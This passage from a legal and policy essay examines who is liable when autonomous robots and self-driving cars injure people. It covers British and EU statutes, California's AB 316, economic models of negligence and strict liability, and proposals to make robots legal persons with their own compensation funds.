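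Cutting the power also stops the motors from holding the robot up. ugo's *For your safety* warns that after an emergency stop, the arm of one of its wheeled robots falls under its own weight. A humanoid's whole body may fall. If a rigid pole as tall as NEO toppled, its top would hit the floor at √(3gh), where h is its height, or about 7 metres a second. A robot would probably crumple and land more slowly, but it could still hurt a small child.

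### Snow machines in Ontario

Small businesses are more likely to encounter autonomous robots outdoors. In *Autonomous winter machines are here. Ontario's liability law is still catching up*, Hendry (2026) describes GPS-guided snowploughs, delivery robots and machines that clear snow from private property. Kanon Clifford, an Ottawa-area injury lawyer, lists accidents his firm has seen or expects, without saying which are which. A plough driver may rely too much on automatic steering and hit a pedestrian. A machine may slide on ice, or its battery may fail in extreme cold. A delivery robot may block a pavement and trip someone, or fail to detect a wheelchair, a pushchair or a small child.

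The possible defendants Clifford names include the operator or supervisor, the city, the property owner, the manufacturer or software developer, and any outside firm that updates the software or recalibrates the sensors. A shopping-centre owner who runs a snow robot in the car park may be liable for supervising or maintaining it badly, or for choosing one unfit for the job. An owner can therefore be at fault without understanding the robot's model, for example by sending the robot out despite a forecast of freezing rain.

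This makes the commercial owner easier to hold liable than a family with a NEO. Ontario law already requires those who control premises to keep them reasonably safe, and a business chooses to put the robot among strangers. But the business may be no better able than the family to find out why the robot slid. Clifford says evidence such as GPS data and sensor records can disappear quickly.

The victim may also have to act quickly, because claims against an Ontario municipality over winter maintenance typically require written notice within ten days. That rule comes from the city's duty to keep roads in repair, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers someone hit by the city's machine. A cautious victim would give notice anyway, perhaps before learning whether a driver or a computer was steering.

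### A visitor in the hallway

Suppose a woman tells her household humanoid to clear the hallway. The robot picks up a box, steps backwards and knocks down a friend of hers who has just come in, breaking his wrist. The robot is working alone with up-to-date software, and one company made both the robot and its AI model.

The friend's best claim is probably against the manufacturer. Homes ordinarily have visitors, so he can argue that a robot sold for homes should check behind itself or move more slowly when carrying something. His claim against the woman is weaker, unless she let him in knowing that the robot was moving boxes behind the door. He may sue her anyway, because home insurance often covers injuries to guests.

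Her legal position would be worse if she had ignored an update for two months after the manufacturer told her it would stop the robot stepping backwards into people. A court could well find it careless to keep using the old version. As with the mower's dirty lens, the friend would still have to prove that the update would have prevented his wrist injury. The manufacturer would also be liable, since it sold the faulty version. If it could see that her robot had not been updated, it could have blocked heavy lifting until she installed the fix.

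If a remote operator was moving the robot, the operator's employer becomes the obvious defendant, because an operator, unlike a robot, can commit a wrong for which an employer is liable. If the operator is a contractor, the company may deny that it was the employer, and the friend would then need to show that the company itself had been careless.

The company might try to blame the operator, who could become a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. The operator sees the hallway through the robot's cameras, perhaps with a delay. If the software blurs people to protect their privacy, the operator may also find it harder to tell that the friend is about to step forward. The company chose those conditions, so it should answer for them even if the operator also made a mistake.

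Suppose instead that the woman gave an ambiguous order, such as "Get everything out of the hallway," and the robot treated her friend as one of the things to move. It seems unfair to call her careless, because a human cleaner would have understood her. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) gives a similar example in which robots told to "keep the house tidy" arrange to throw away expired items. Haklidir proposes that robots ask for explicit consent before any irreversible action, including physical contact with a vulnerable person.

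The wording of instructions can greatly affect how a VLA behaves. Machine Herald (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says that π0.7's success rate at cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer rose from 5% to 95% after about half an hour spent refining the instructions. If engineers need that long to find the right words, a manufacturer can hardly blame an owner for using ordinary ones. An owner who told the robot to push past anyone in its way would be a more likely defendant than the manufacturer.

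Finally, the model may come from another company. *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026) reports that Robot.com's R-noid, a wheeled humanoid for kitchens and warehouses, already runs on Physical Intelligence's AI. If a robot like this knocked the friend down, he could still sue the company that sold the finished product, because American law generally makes that company liable for defective parts too. He could also sue the model supplier if the model was defective, or if the supplier had substantially helped to build it into the robot.

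The two companies would probably blame each other. The robot maker could say that the model made the robot step backward, and the supplier could answer that the robot had no rear-facing camera. American courts disagree about when software counts as a product. The woman has even less control in this version, because the company she bought from may be unable to retrain the model.

### Injuries, standards and lawsuits so far

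*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) cites several reports of more industrial injuries after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. Such an increase does not show that the AI caused the injuries, since a faster production line can also hurt more people. There is even less evidence for homes. Waymo publishes its mileage and must report crashes, but makers of household robots do not have to publish how many hours their machines work. In the United States they must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard, but these reports do not provide an injury rate.

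In the best-known lawsuit over humanoid safety, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, alleges that the company fired him days after his most direct safety complaints. He sued in federal court in California in November 2025. According to the suit, a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, and Gruendel had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure says that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

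A win for Gruendel would not settle who pays when a robot injures an owner or visitor, but the case could still matter to those people. If the company's internal tests, which customers have no practical way to run at home, showed dangerous forces, a future victim could use them to argue that the company knew of the risk. The victims in the Key Largo crash used Tesla's records of McGee's strikeouts in the same way.

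1X does publish one measure of impact. It lists a head injury criterion, or HIC, below 250 for NEO. Crash-test engineers calculate this number from the acceleration *a* of a dummy's head, in multiples of gravity:

HIC = max { (t₂ − t₁) · [ (1 / (t₂ − t₁)) ∫ a dt ]^2.5 }

The integral runs from t₁ to t₂, and engineers choose the short interval that gives the highest value. US car safety rules generally allow up to 700 over 15 milliseconds, so a figure below 250 is reassuring for a blow to the head. But 1X's specification doesn't give the speed of the blow or say which part of the robot hit the head. The figure also doesn't cover the friend's broken wrist, because the floor caused that injury.

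Existing safety standards only partly fit household humanoids. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, but it dates from 2014, before anyone sold a walking humanoid for housework. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively keep their balance, but it was for industrial machines. The EU's new Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. Haklidir notes that the regulation requires manufacturers to assess the hazards of people and robots sharing a space, and has specific provisions for machinery whose behaviour evolves.

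No reported court decision settles who is liable when an autonomous household humanoid injures someone, and Hendry cites none for Ontario's snow machines. Lawyers therefore have to argue from cases about cars, dangerous premises and ordinary defective products. None of those cases establishes how quickly a family must install a robot's update, or how carefully the family must word its orders to the robot.

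## Laws that assign liability without owner control

Legislators can decide in advance who pays when a robot injures someone, so that the victim does not have to argue from cases about very different machines. Britain requires the insurer to pay when a self-driving car injures someone. The European Union has rewritten its law on defective products to make manufacturers liable for software, updates and learned behaviour. Both sets of rules apply whether or not the owner could have predicted or stopped what the machine did. As of early December 2026, neither had been much help to people hit by driverless cars, because the British government could not yet authorise such cars and the new EU rules cover only products marketed after 9 December.

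### Who answers for a self-driving car in Britain

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies to cars that pass a "self-driving test". To pass, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally, in at least some places and conditions, without anyone monitoring it in order to step in immediately. Tesla's supervised software would therefore fail. The government must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the human averages in Waymo's crash comparisons.

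Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity at all times. This is usually the manufacturer or software developer, and it has general responsibility for ensuring that the car keeps passing the test. It must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job. Its responsibility continues after the sale, so it cannot pass that responsibility to the buyer. The government has grounds to suspend an authorisation after a single traffic infraction, and one authorisation may cover every car of a given type.

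The company owes these duties to the government. An injured cyclist cannot claim damages from it just because it is the authorised entity, and would still have to show a defect or carelessness.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" when the system is on and she could take control but is not doing so. She commits no criminal offence through the way the car drives, even if it runs a red light while she is reading.

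She loses this protection if the car prompts her to take over and she has not done so by the end of the transition period. The period must be long enough for her to prepare and take control, and the car must cope safely if she does not respond. A warning as late as Autopilot's before the Key Largo crash would not be enough. The protection also does not cover unpaid tolls, leaving the car parked illegally, or tampering with the car so that it drives itself where it should not. She still has to be sober and hold a licence. She also commits an offence if she switches the system on when a careful user would have seen that the car was in a dangerous state.

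These exceptions mostly cover things the user can control, such as staying sober, answering a request to take over and noticing a smashed sensor. If prosecutors charge her anyway, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time, and the best evidence will usually be the car's records.

### The insurer pays first

An older statute, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, governs compensation. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place, the insurer is liable for the damage. The victim need not prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The person behind the wheel can also claim for her own injuries, unless the accident happened wholly because she negligently let the car drive itself when that was not appropriate. As in other claims, a victim who was partly to blame receives less.

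The word "caused" may be hard to apply. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked SUV, and a driverless car brakes perfectly but still hits her. A human driver who did the same would owe nothing. Under the 2018 Act, a court might decide that the car caused the accident because it struck the child, or that her dash into the road was the only cause. The Act allows for the car to be one cause among several, but does not define a cause. If judges ask whether the car could have driven better, they will revive much of the argument about negligence that the Act was meant to avoid.

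The Act also requires the insurer to pay an injured stranger when a crash results directly from the owner's failure to install an update that she knew, or ought to have known, was critical to safety. The insurer can then recover the money from the owner as far as the policy allows, and the policy may exclude her own injuries.

After paying, the insurer can pursue anyone else who was liable to the victim, including the manufacturer. The insurer must prove the defect or carelessness, which the victim did not have to prove. It is much better placed to do so than an individual victim, because it can spread the cost of an expert over thousands of policies and may see the same fault in several crashes.

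Insurers still need data from the car, and Kennedys (2024) quotes the government's view that they will rely on it to check where the car was, whether it was driving itself and who was at fault. The 2024 Act lets the government require self-driving entities to share information with insurers, which could spare future claimants from hiring a hacker, as the Key Largo victims did. The Act will also make it easier to prove that a car was driving itself. The current definition requires that nobody controls the car and nobody needs to monitor it, which can be disputed. Under the new definition, it is enough that an authorised feature was engaged.

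### What is in force in Britain

The insurer's liability has been law since 21 April 2021, but it covers only vehicles on an official list, which was still empty when Parliament passed the 2024 Act. Authorisation will eventually replace the list. The revised text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* shows that the provisions on authorisation, self-driving entities and users-in-charge were not yet in force in June 2026. The government must first have a statement of safety principles in effect. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) tells Parliament to expect the statement in 2027. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* puts full implementation in the second half of that year.

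Other parts of the Act started sooner. Since January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving software. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* records that most rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May. From 7 January 2027, companies will commit an offence if their marketing is likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised car can drive itself, according to Morgan Lewis' *New restrictions on advertising self driving vehicles in the UK* (2026).

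London's first self-driving taxi service does not use the new driverless permits. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September in cars that Transport for London had licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and is legally responsible throughout the journey. When the service began, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. The government issues these permits, but only with Transport for London's consent (London Assembly Transport Committee, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, 2026).

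### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* states that the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. A robot sold in November 2026 therefore remains under the old rules, even if it injures someone in 2030.

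Lawyers argued for decades about whether software counted as a product under the 1985 directive. The new directive covers software, whether it is built into a machine, downloaded or accessed through the cloud. If a household robot runs on another company's AI model and a defect in that model causes harm, the victim can claim from that company as well as from the robot's manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

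The directive also changes the time at which a court judges the product. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went on sale. That defence made sense for products that don't change after sale, such as kettles, but a robot's manufacturer may keep control for years through its ability to supply updates. Under the new rules, the manufacturer cannot use the defence if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update that the robot needed to stay safe. The change would cover defects like Waymo's school-bus fault, which came from a software release long after the cars had entered service.

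Under the EU directive, courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Matthias thought it unfair to hold manufacturers liable for such behaviour, but the EU treats the decision to sell a product capable of it as a reason for liability.

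The victim still has to prove a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Three changes make this easier. If the victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim need only show that the product was probably defective or that a defect probably caused the injury. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

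Manufacturers are not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control, although member states may restrict this defence. This defence is the closest the directive comes to Matthias's argument. A company that receives data from its whole fleet will find the defence difficult to use after the first few similar accidents. The company can also point out that a safer later version does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

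### The withdrawn EU proposal and California's AB 316

The new directive covers manufacturers and other companies that supply products, but not an owner who uses a robot carelessly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, to presume that the defendant's fault had led to what the system did, once the victim had proved that fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal later that year. A pedestrian who blames a shop for running its delivery robot on an icy pavement must therefore rely on national rules of proof.

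California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars them from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

AB 316 removes a defense but does not create a new ground for liability. Waymo could not defeat a claim by saying that the car made the decision by itself, but in a negligence case it could still argue that it had designed and tested the car carefully. The law also covers people who only use AI. A family whose humanoid robot knocked over a guest could not blame the robot's autonomy, though the guest would still have to show that the family had been careless. Defendants can also still dispute foreseeability, so a company may be able to use much the same facts to argue that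 no reasonable developer would have expected the robot to behave as it did.

### One crash under both sets of rules

Suppose that in October 2028, when both sets of rules are fully in force, a woman is reading email in the driving seat of a driverless car she bought that summer. Three weeks earlier, an update changed how the software recognises bicycles. At dusk the car fails to recognise a cyclist towing a child's trailer, hits him without braking and breaks his leg. The trailer is empty, his lights are on and the woman has installed every update.

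If this happens in Leeds, the cyclist claims from the woman's insurer. He has to prove that the car was driving itself, that it caused the crash and what the injury has cost him. Nobody has to examine the update before he gets paid. The woman has committed no offence, because the car never signalled her to take over.

The insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Because Britain has left the EU, the insurer would rely on negligence or on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the 1985 directive, unless Parliament has changed the law by then. It would need to prove a defect without the EU's new presumptions, and might have to argue that a downloaded update counts as a product. If the claim fails, the insurer bears the loss and motorists pay for it through their premiums.

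If the crash happens in an EU country, the cyclist can sue the manufacturer under the new directive. He might begin with a witness who saw that the car did not brake, and ask for its sensor records and the company's tests of the update. Hitting a well-lit cyclist without slowing down could count as an obvious malfunction. If the car company bought its driving software from another firm, he can claim the whole amount from either company and leave them to divide it.

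The cyclist may not need to sue the manufacturer, because each member state still has its own law on motor accidents. Under Germany's strict liability for car owners, the woman's insurer would have to pay. In Ireland, a claim against a motorist normally depends on negligence, and the woman was doing nothing wrong, so the cyclist would have to rely mostly on the directive.

| Claim | What the cyclist must prove, besides his losses |
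|---|---|
| Britain, against the insurer | The car was driving itself and caused the crash |
| Germany, against the owner's insurer | The operation of the car caused his injury |
| Ireland, against the owner | She was careless, and this caused his injury |
| Any EU country, against the manufacturer | A defect caused his injury, though the court may presume the defect, the causal link or both |

Suppose the update was good, and the crash happened because the woman had ignored it for two months. In Britain the insurer still pays the cyclist and may recover the money from her. In the EU, the manufacturer remains liable to him if her version was defective, because another person's carelessness does not reduce what he can claim. The manufacturer may be able to seek a contribution from her under national law.

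### What liability does to care, use and research

Lawyers tend to ask who should pay for a crash after it happens, while economists ask how a liability rule will change people's behavior beforehand. In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison of negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, people take reasonable care because they have to pay for accidents if they don't. But they don't pay for accidents that happen despite their care, so they have no financial reason to drive less or run a robot less often. Under strict liability they pay for those accidents too, which discourages unnecessary use as well as carelessness.

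Robots complicate this comparison because some of the most valuable safety work is research by the manufacturer. A court can see that an owner left a sensor dirty, but it is much harder to show that a company should have discovered a better way to train its network.

Suppose a shop keeps a delivery robot whose accidents, without any precautions, cause £300 of harm a year on average. The shop can reduce this by £100 by spending £50 a year on cleaning the sensors and checking for ice. The manufacturer can reduce it by another £100 by spending £60 a year per robot on research. Society does best if both spend the money, because the total cost of precautions and accidents, excluding the cost of building the robot, is then lowest, at £210 (£50 + £60 + £100).

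| Who pays for accidents | Does the shop take care? | Does the manufacturer do the research? | Harm left | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop, if careless; otherwise the victim | Yes | No | £200 | £250 |
| The shop, always | Yes | Only if buyers can tell that the robot is safer | £200 or £100 | £250 or £210 |
| The manufacturer, always | No | Yes | £200 | £260 |
| The shop, if careless; otherwise the manufacturer | Yes | Yes | £100 | £210 |

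If the shop always pays for accidents, it would be willing to spend up to £100 a year more on a safer robot, which would give the manufacturer a reason to do the research. But a small shop has no good way to compare the accident rates of two robots. If the manufacturer always pays, the shop can save £50 by leaving the sensors dirty.

### Manufacturers and the losses nobody caused by carelessness

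The last row of the table is a proposal by the law and economics scholars Guerra, Parisi and Pi. They set out the legal problem in *Liability for robots I* (2021), and in a companion paper they call their solution "manufacturer residual liability". Under this rule, owners and victims bear the cost of accidents caused by their own negligence. The manufacturer pays for accidents in which nobody was negligent, even if no one can identify a defect.

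Some of these accidents come from what Guerra and colleagues call "design limitations", in which a robot behaves badly because it meets circumstances nobody foresaw. For example, a car's software might not know that one stretch of road is unusually slippery or that teenagers use a certain street for drag racing. They argue that ordinary product liability cannot treat every such omission as a design flaw, so the victim may get nothing. If manufacturers had to pay, they would have a reason to build cars that learn about the slippery stretch and warn other cars.

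The rule also affects how many robots people use. Under ordinary negligence, the shop spends £50 a year on care and ignores the £200 of harm that remains. If the robot is worth £150 a year to the shop, the shop will keep it, although care and accidents together cost £250. Under residual liability, the manufacturer spends £60 on research and pays £100 in compensation, so it charges £160 more. The robot now costs the shop £210 a year, so the shop goes back to delivering by hand.

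This works best when the manufacturer charges by the month or the mile. If it adds its expected liability to a one-off purchase price, fewer people will buy the robot, but those who do will have no extra reason to use it less.

A greater problem is that the manufacturer avoids liability whenever the owner was negligent, so after every accident it will look for evidence of negligence, such as a dirty sensor or an ignored warning. The rule could strengthen the incentive to use owners as a moral crumple zone. Read literally, it would have meant that Tesla owed nothing for the Key Largo crash, because McGee was careless. Ordinary defect claims should remain available alongside the proposal, or manufacturers will have too little reason to design for owners who predictably stop paying attention.

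Neither Britain nor the EU has adopted the proposal. In Britain, the insurer pays for the £100 of harm that is left when nobody was careless and the car had no defect, and recovers the money through premiums. Manufacturers may still feel some pressure, because insurers can charge more for models that crash more often. Under the EU directive, the victim bears that £100 unless a national law, such as Germany's, makes somebody else pay.

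Aviation shows that holding the operator liable can work for some buyers. Guerra and colleagues find that US courts have generally made airlines, rather than autopilot manufacturers, pay for accidents the systems cause. Manufacturers protected themselves with careful disclaimers and warnings and rarely settled. Today pilots must monitor the autopilot and override it if it becomes unsafe. But an airline employs engineers and can bargain with Boeing over a safety feature, while a family with one car has no engineers and no such bargaining power. An insurer that covers half a million such families has bargaining power closer to an airline's.

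### Vladeck's case for strict liability

David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *Machines Without Principals* (2014). He sees no need for new rules as long as people plainly shape a machine's decisions, because the machine is then their agent or tool. Fully autonomous machines are harder to view that way. His example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of its ship's crew. An employee who abandons the employer's business to pursue his own scheme stops being the employer's agent, and Vladeck suggests that HAL did much the same.

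A driverless car that misjudges a junction isn't pursuing its own aims, so the comparison is less helpful for ordinary crashes. Vladeck's practical argument is better. He expects existing product liability law to deal with most accidents involving driverless cars, but thinks the cause of some will be impossible to prove. For those, he recommends strict liability for the companies that created the car. The victim did nothing wrong, the companies can spread the cost through their prices, and everyone avoids an expensive search for a fault that may never be found. If several companies built the car, he would let courts treat them as a common enterprise, so that the victim need not work out whose component failed.

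Guerra and colleagues care most about incentives, so they need a court to investigate whether the owner was careless; otherwise she may stop taking care. Vladeck cares most about compensating victims and reducing legal costs, and he was thinking of cars whose occupants have nothing to do, where such an inquiry would be pointless. His rule suits a Waymo passenger, but there is a stronger case for keeping some liability on the owner of a household robot, who chooses its chores and installs its updates.

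### Would liability slow down robots that save lives?

Guerra and colleagues expect robots to cause far fewer accidents than people do, and they warn that a bad liability rule could stop the technology from advancing. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled the effects of delaying driverless cars. They found that releasing the cars when they were only 10% safer than the average human driver would nearly always save more lives over the long run than waiting until they were almost perfect.

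Abbott's example, in which a company pays for 30 injuries while more dangerous human drivers pay for only 20, shows how strict liability could cause such a delay. The effect depends on how much human drivers pay for the harm they cause. Waymo reports 0.86 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 2.49 for human drivers in Los Angeles. Assuming crashes cost the same on average for both, a rule that made Waymo liable for every one of its crashes would put it at a disadvantage only if human drivers paid for less than about 35% of the harm they cause.

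In most injury crashes between human drivers, at least one driver is careless, so the true share may well be above 35%. However, many victims never claim, and many drivers carry too little insurance to cover a serious injury, so Abbott's figure of 20% is not absurd. But the calculation also overstates what Waymo would owe, because a human driver who rear-ends a Waymo car would still pay under either proposal.

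Vladeck replies that companies may invest more under a strict but predictable rule than under one that leaves them guessing how a court will assign fault. This is plausible for Waymo, which can estimate its liability costs from hundreds of millions of miles of driving. A start-up with fifty cars has too little data to do this, and compensating one paralysed victim could bankrupt it. It would have to buy insurance priced to reflect how little anyone knew about its software. Some promising companies might not survive this, although the same uncertainty is a reason to be careful about putting their cars on the road.

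A stronger version of the objection is that a driverless car that replaces a bad driver protects cyclists and pedestrians who pay the manufacturer nothing, so the company receives too little reward for the lives it saves. A government that wants driverless cars sooner could subsidise them from taxes, so that everyone who benefits from safer roads helps to pay. Excusing the company from paying the people its cars injure is a poor way to make up the difference, because it puts the cost on a few victims and gives the company less reason to prevent the remaining crashes.

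The objection is much weaker for most other robots. Nobody has shown that a humanoid that folds laundry or a lawn mower with a learned controller saves any lives, so there is less to lose if liability makes them slightly more expensive. Yet Britain's rules on insurers do not apply to these robots, because the 2018 and 2024 Acts cover only road vehicles. Perlo and colleagues argue more broadly that rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not cover all the risks of newer machines, and they call for clearer liability. The EU directive would help the neighbour with the cut hand if she lived in France and the mower was new, but in Devon she would still have to prove that the owner was careless or the mower defective.

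## Proposals to make the robot itself a legal person

Some lawyers and politicians would help people like the neighbour in Devon by making the robot itself liable. She would sue the mower, which would have its own money. Legislators would first have to make the mower a legal person, meaning anyone or anything that can own property, owe debts and go to court in its own name. Every human being and every registered company is a legal person.

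### The European Parliament's electronic persons

The best-known proposal is paragraph 59(f) of *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution the European Parliament passed in February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. It is one of six legal solutions the resolution lists for the European Commission to study. It suggests a new legal status for robots "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

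The members thought existing law worked when a victim could trace the harm to someone who could have foreseen and avoided it. They expected it to fail once robots made autonomous decisions, because nobody could then identify who should pay. This is a legal version of Matthias's responsibility gap. The members described a robot's autonomy as purely technological and did not suggest that robots had minds.

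The other five solutions concern money and records, and none requires a new kind of legal person. Manufacturers or owners of some kinds of robot would have to buy insurance. The members wanted this insurance to cover everyone in the supply chain, whereas motor insurance covers drivers' mistakes. A compensation fund would pay where there was no insurance. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to a fund might have limited liability in return. Each robot would have a number on an EU register, so that anyone who dealt with it could look up its fund, the contributors and the fund's limit on payments for property damage.

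Paragraph 59(f) was a tentative request. In the same resolution, the members said that for now responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. Their outline of the law they wanted included the register, the insurance and the fund, but not electronic persons.

In April 2018, a group of AI and robotics experts sent the European Commission an open letter against making robots legal persons. Pagallo (2018) explains in *Apples, oranges, robots* that the signatories rejected three models for a robot's legal status. They argued that treating a robot like a human being would conflict with European human rights law, that a company was a poor model because people represent and direct it, and that a trust was a poor model because it would still need a human trustee. Legislators could answer the point about companies by requiring every electronic person to have a human representative, but a victim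 might then reasonably ask why the people who appointed the representative should not pay.

The Commission did not have to act on the resolution, although the law firm Dentons notes that it had to give reasons for refusing. In April 2018 it published its plans for AI, which Pagallo points out do not mention electronic persons. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said in another resolution that legal personality for AI systems was unnecessary. The EU later extended manufacturers' liability instead.

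### A fund of its own

Under a status like the one in 59(f), the owner or manufacturer would register the robot and give it money, an insurance policy or both. A person it injured would sue it by its registration number, and a human representative or the insurer would defend the case. Any damages would come from the robot's money or insurance.

Legislators would still have to choose a test for liability. They could make the robot pay for all the harm it caused, or only for harm caused when it performed worse than some standard. If they chose a standard, they would again face the arguments about the reasonable driver and the reasonable computer.

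Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the robot's liability replaced that of its owner and manufacturer or was added to it. If a company cannot pay its debts, its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. But if an employee carelessly runs someone over in the company's van, both the employee and the company are liable. The victim can also sue the manufacturer if the van had defective brakes. Making a robot a legal person would therefore protect its owner and manufacturer only if a separate rule limited what they must pay.

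Pagallo, who teaches law at the University of Turin, draws on a model from Roman law, which treated enslaved people as property even though many of them ran businesses for their masters. A master could set aside a peculium, a sum of money or property for the slave to manage. If the slave ran up debts, creditors could sue the master, but usually only up to the value of the peculium. This limit protected the master from ruin, and traders knew they could claim against the peculium.

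Pagallo suggests a "digital peculium" for shared driverless cars, a fund that would compensate road-accident victims as public funds do now. In Roman law, a slave could manage a peculium without being a legal person, so a robot could also have a fund without legal personhood. Pagallo recommends setting aside full legal personhood for robots in the medium term and testing arrangements like this instead.

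The Roman model fits robot accidents less well than business deals, because the peculium mainly limited liability for business debts. When a slave injured someone, the master generally had to pay for the harm or hand over the slave. A trader could ask about the peculium before lending money, but the neighbour with the cut hand never agreed to deal with the mower. If the owner could settle her claim by handing over the used mower, she would get very little.

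### When the damages exceed the fund

Suppose a shop's delivery robot is an electronic person with €30,000 in its fund and an insurance policy that pays up to €250,000. It knocks a woman off her bicycle, and a court awards her €900,000 for a spinal injury. Selling the robot raises another €10,000. She collects €290,000, which leaves €610,000 unpaid.

| Rule about other people's liability | Who bears the €610,000 |
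|---|---|
| The robot's liability replaces everyone else's | The cyclist |
| The manufacturer stays liable for defects | The manufacturer, if she proves a defect; otherwise the cyclist |
| The owner must make up the shortfall | The shop, as far as it can pay; then the cyclist |
| A general compensation fund covers shortfalls | Everyone who pays into the fund |

The Parliament's resolution opposed capping damages merely because a robot caused the injury. That would protect the cyclist's right to a €900,000 award, but the robot would have only €290,000 to pay it.

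An insurance policy that covered €5 million would solve her problem whether the robot held it as a legal person or the shop held it and the robot was ordinary property.

Owners could increase the shortfall by dividing their robots among many legal persons. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business into many of them with little money in each. Suppose a company has 100 uninsured delivery robots and has set aside €20,000 for each. If the company is a single legal person, it has €2 million and can pay the cyclist in full. If every robot is a separate person, she can recover only €20,000. Grouping the robots in fives raises that to just €100,000, which fits Zucca's finding that even entities of a few units keep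 most of the liability shield.

A New York taxi owner, William Carlton, used ordinary companies in much the same way. He split his taxis among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. When a man hit by one of the taxis sued him in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), the state's highest court held that this arrangement alone did not make Carlton personally liable.

Keeping all 100 robots in one company helps less if they run the same model. If a faulty update injured ten cyclists as badly as the first, there would be €2 million to pay €9 million in claims, or about 22 cents per euro. Zucca therefore argues that the model's developer should cover nearly all of the loss that companies using the model cannot pay. He would combine the liabilities of entities under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require them to hold capital for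 such claims.

The amount of capital would need some thought. Insurance regulators often require enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. Suppose a fault has a 0.3% chance each year of affecting the whole fleet. A developer could meet the 99.5% standard without holding any capital for that fault, so reducing the chance to 0.1% would not lower its capital requirement. Zucca warns that such rules can give developers almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

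### One defendant, but little deterrence

The main attraction of legal personhood for victims is that they would always know whom to sue. The visitor with the broken wrist could sue the humanoid and leave its maker and the model supplier to argue between themselves. But Britain's 2018 Act offers victims of self-driving cars the same benefit through the insurer, and the car remains ordinary property.

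A judgment against a robot would also do little to prevent the next accident. Sparrow argued that nobody can punish a machine that does not suffer. A frozen policy also does not change when a court takes the robot's money. Engineers could train the policy before any accident with a penalty for causing expensive injuries, but the manufacturer has little financial reason to ask for this if its own money is safe. Companies do not suffer either, but fines can deter them because their owners and managers lose money or jobs. Taking money from a robot's fund would have a similar effect only if somebody had to refill it.

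Pagallo discusses a 2017 article by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who warn of two abuses. People could use robots to protect themselves from liability, and robots could violate people's rights with no one accountable once the money ran out. Pagallo replies that legislators can guard against these abuses with registers, insurance and funds, and should test how well these measures work. He points to Japan, which has used special zones for robot trials since 2003.

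Pagallo's reply is reasonable about underfunding, because a regulator can demand a bigger fund. But the regulator would need to know how often the robots injure people and how badly, and Pagallo concedes that such data are often missing. For household robots, any figure would be close to a guess.

None of these arguments depends on whether robots are conscious. The law already allows companies to owe money though they have no feelings, and gives newborn babies rights long before anyone could hold them liable. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish the legal personhood that the law creates for companies because it is useful from the personhood it recognises in human beings because of what they are. A robot made a legal person only so that it could pay damages would have the same kind of personhood as a company.

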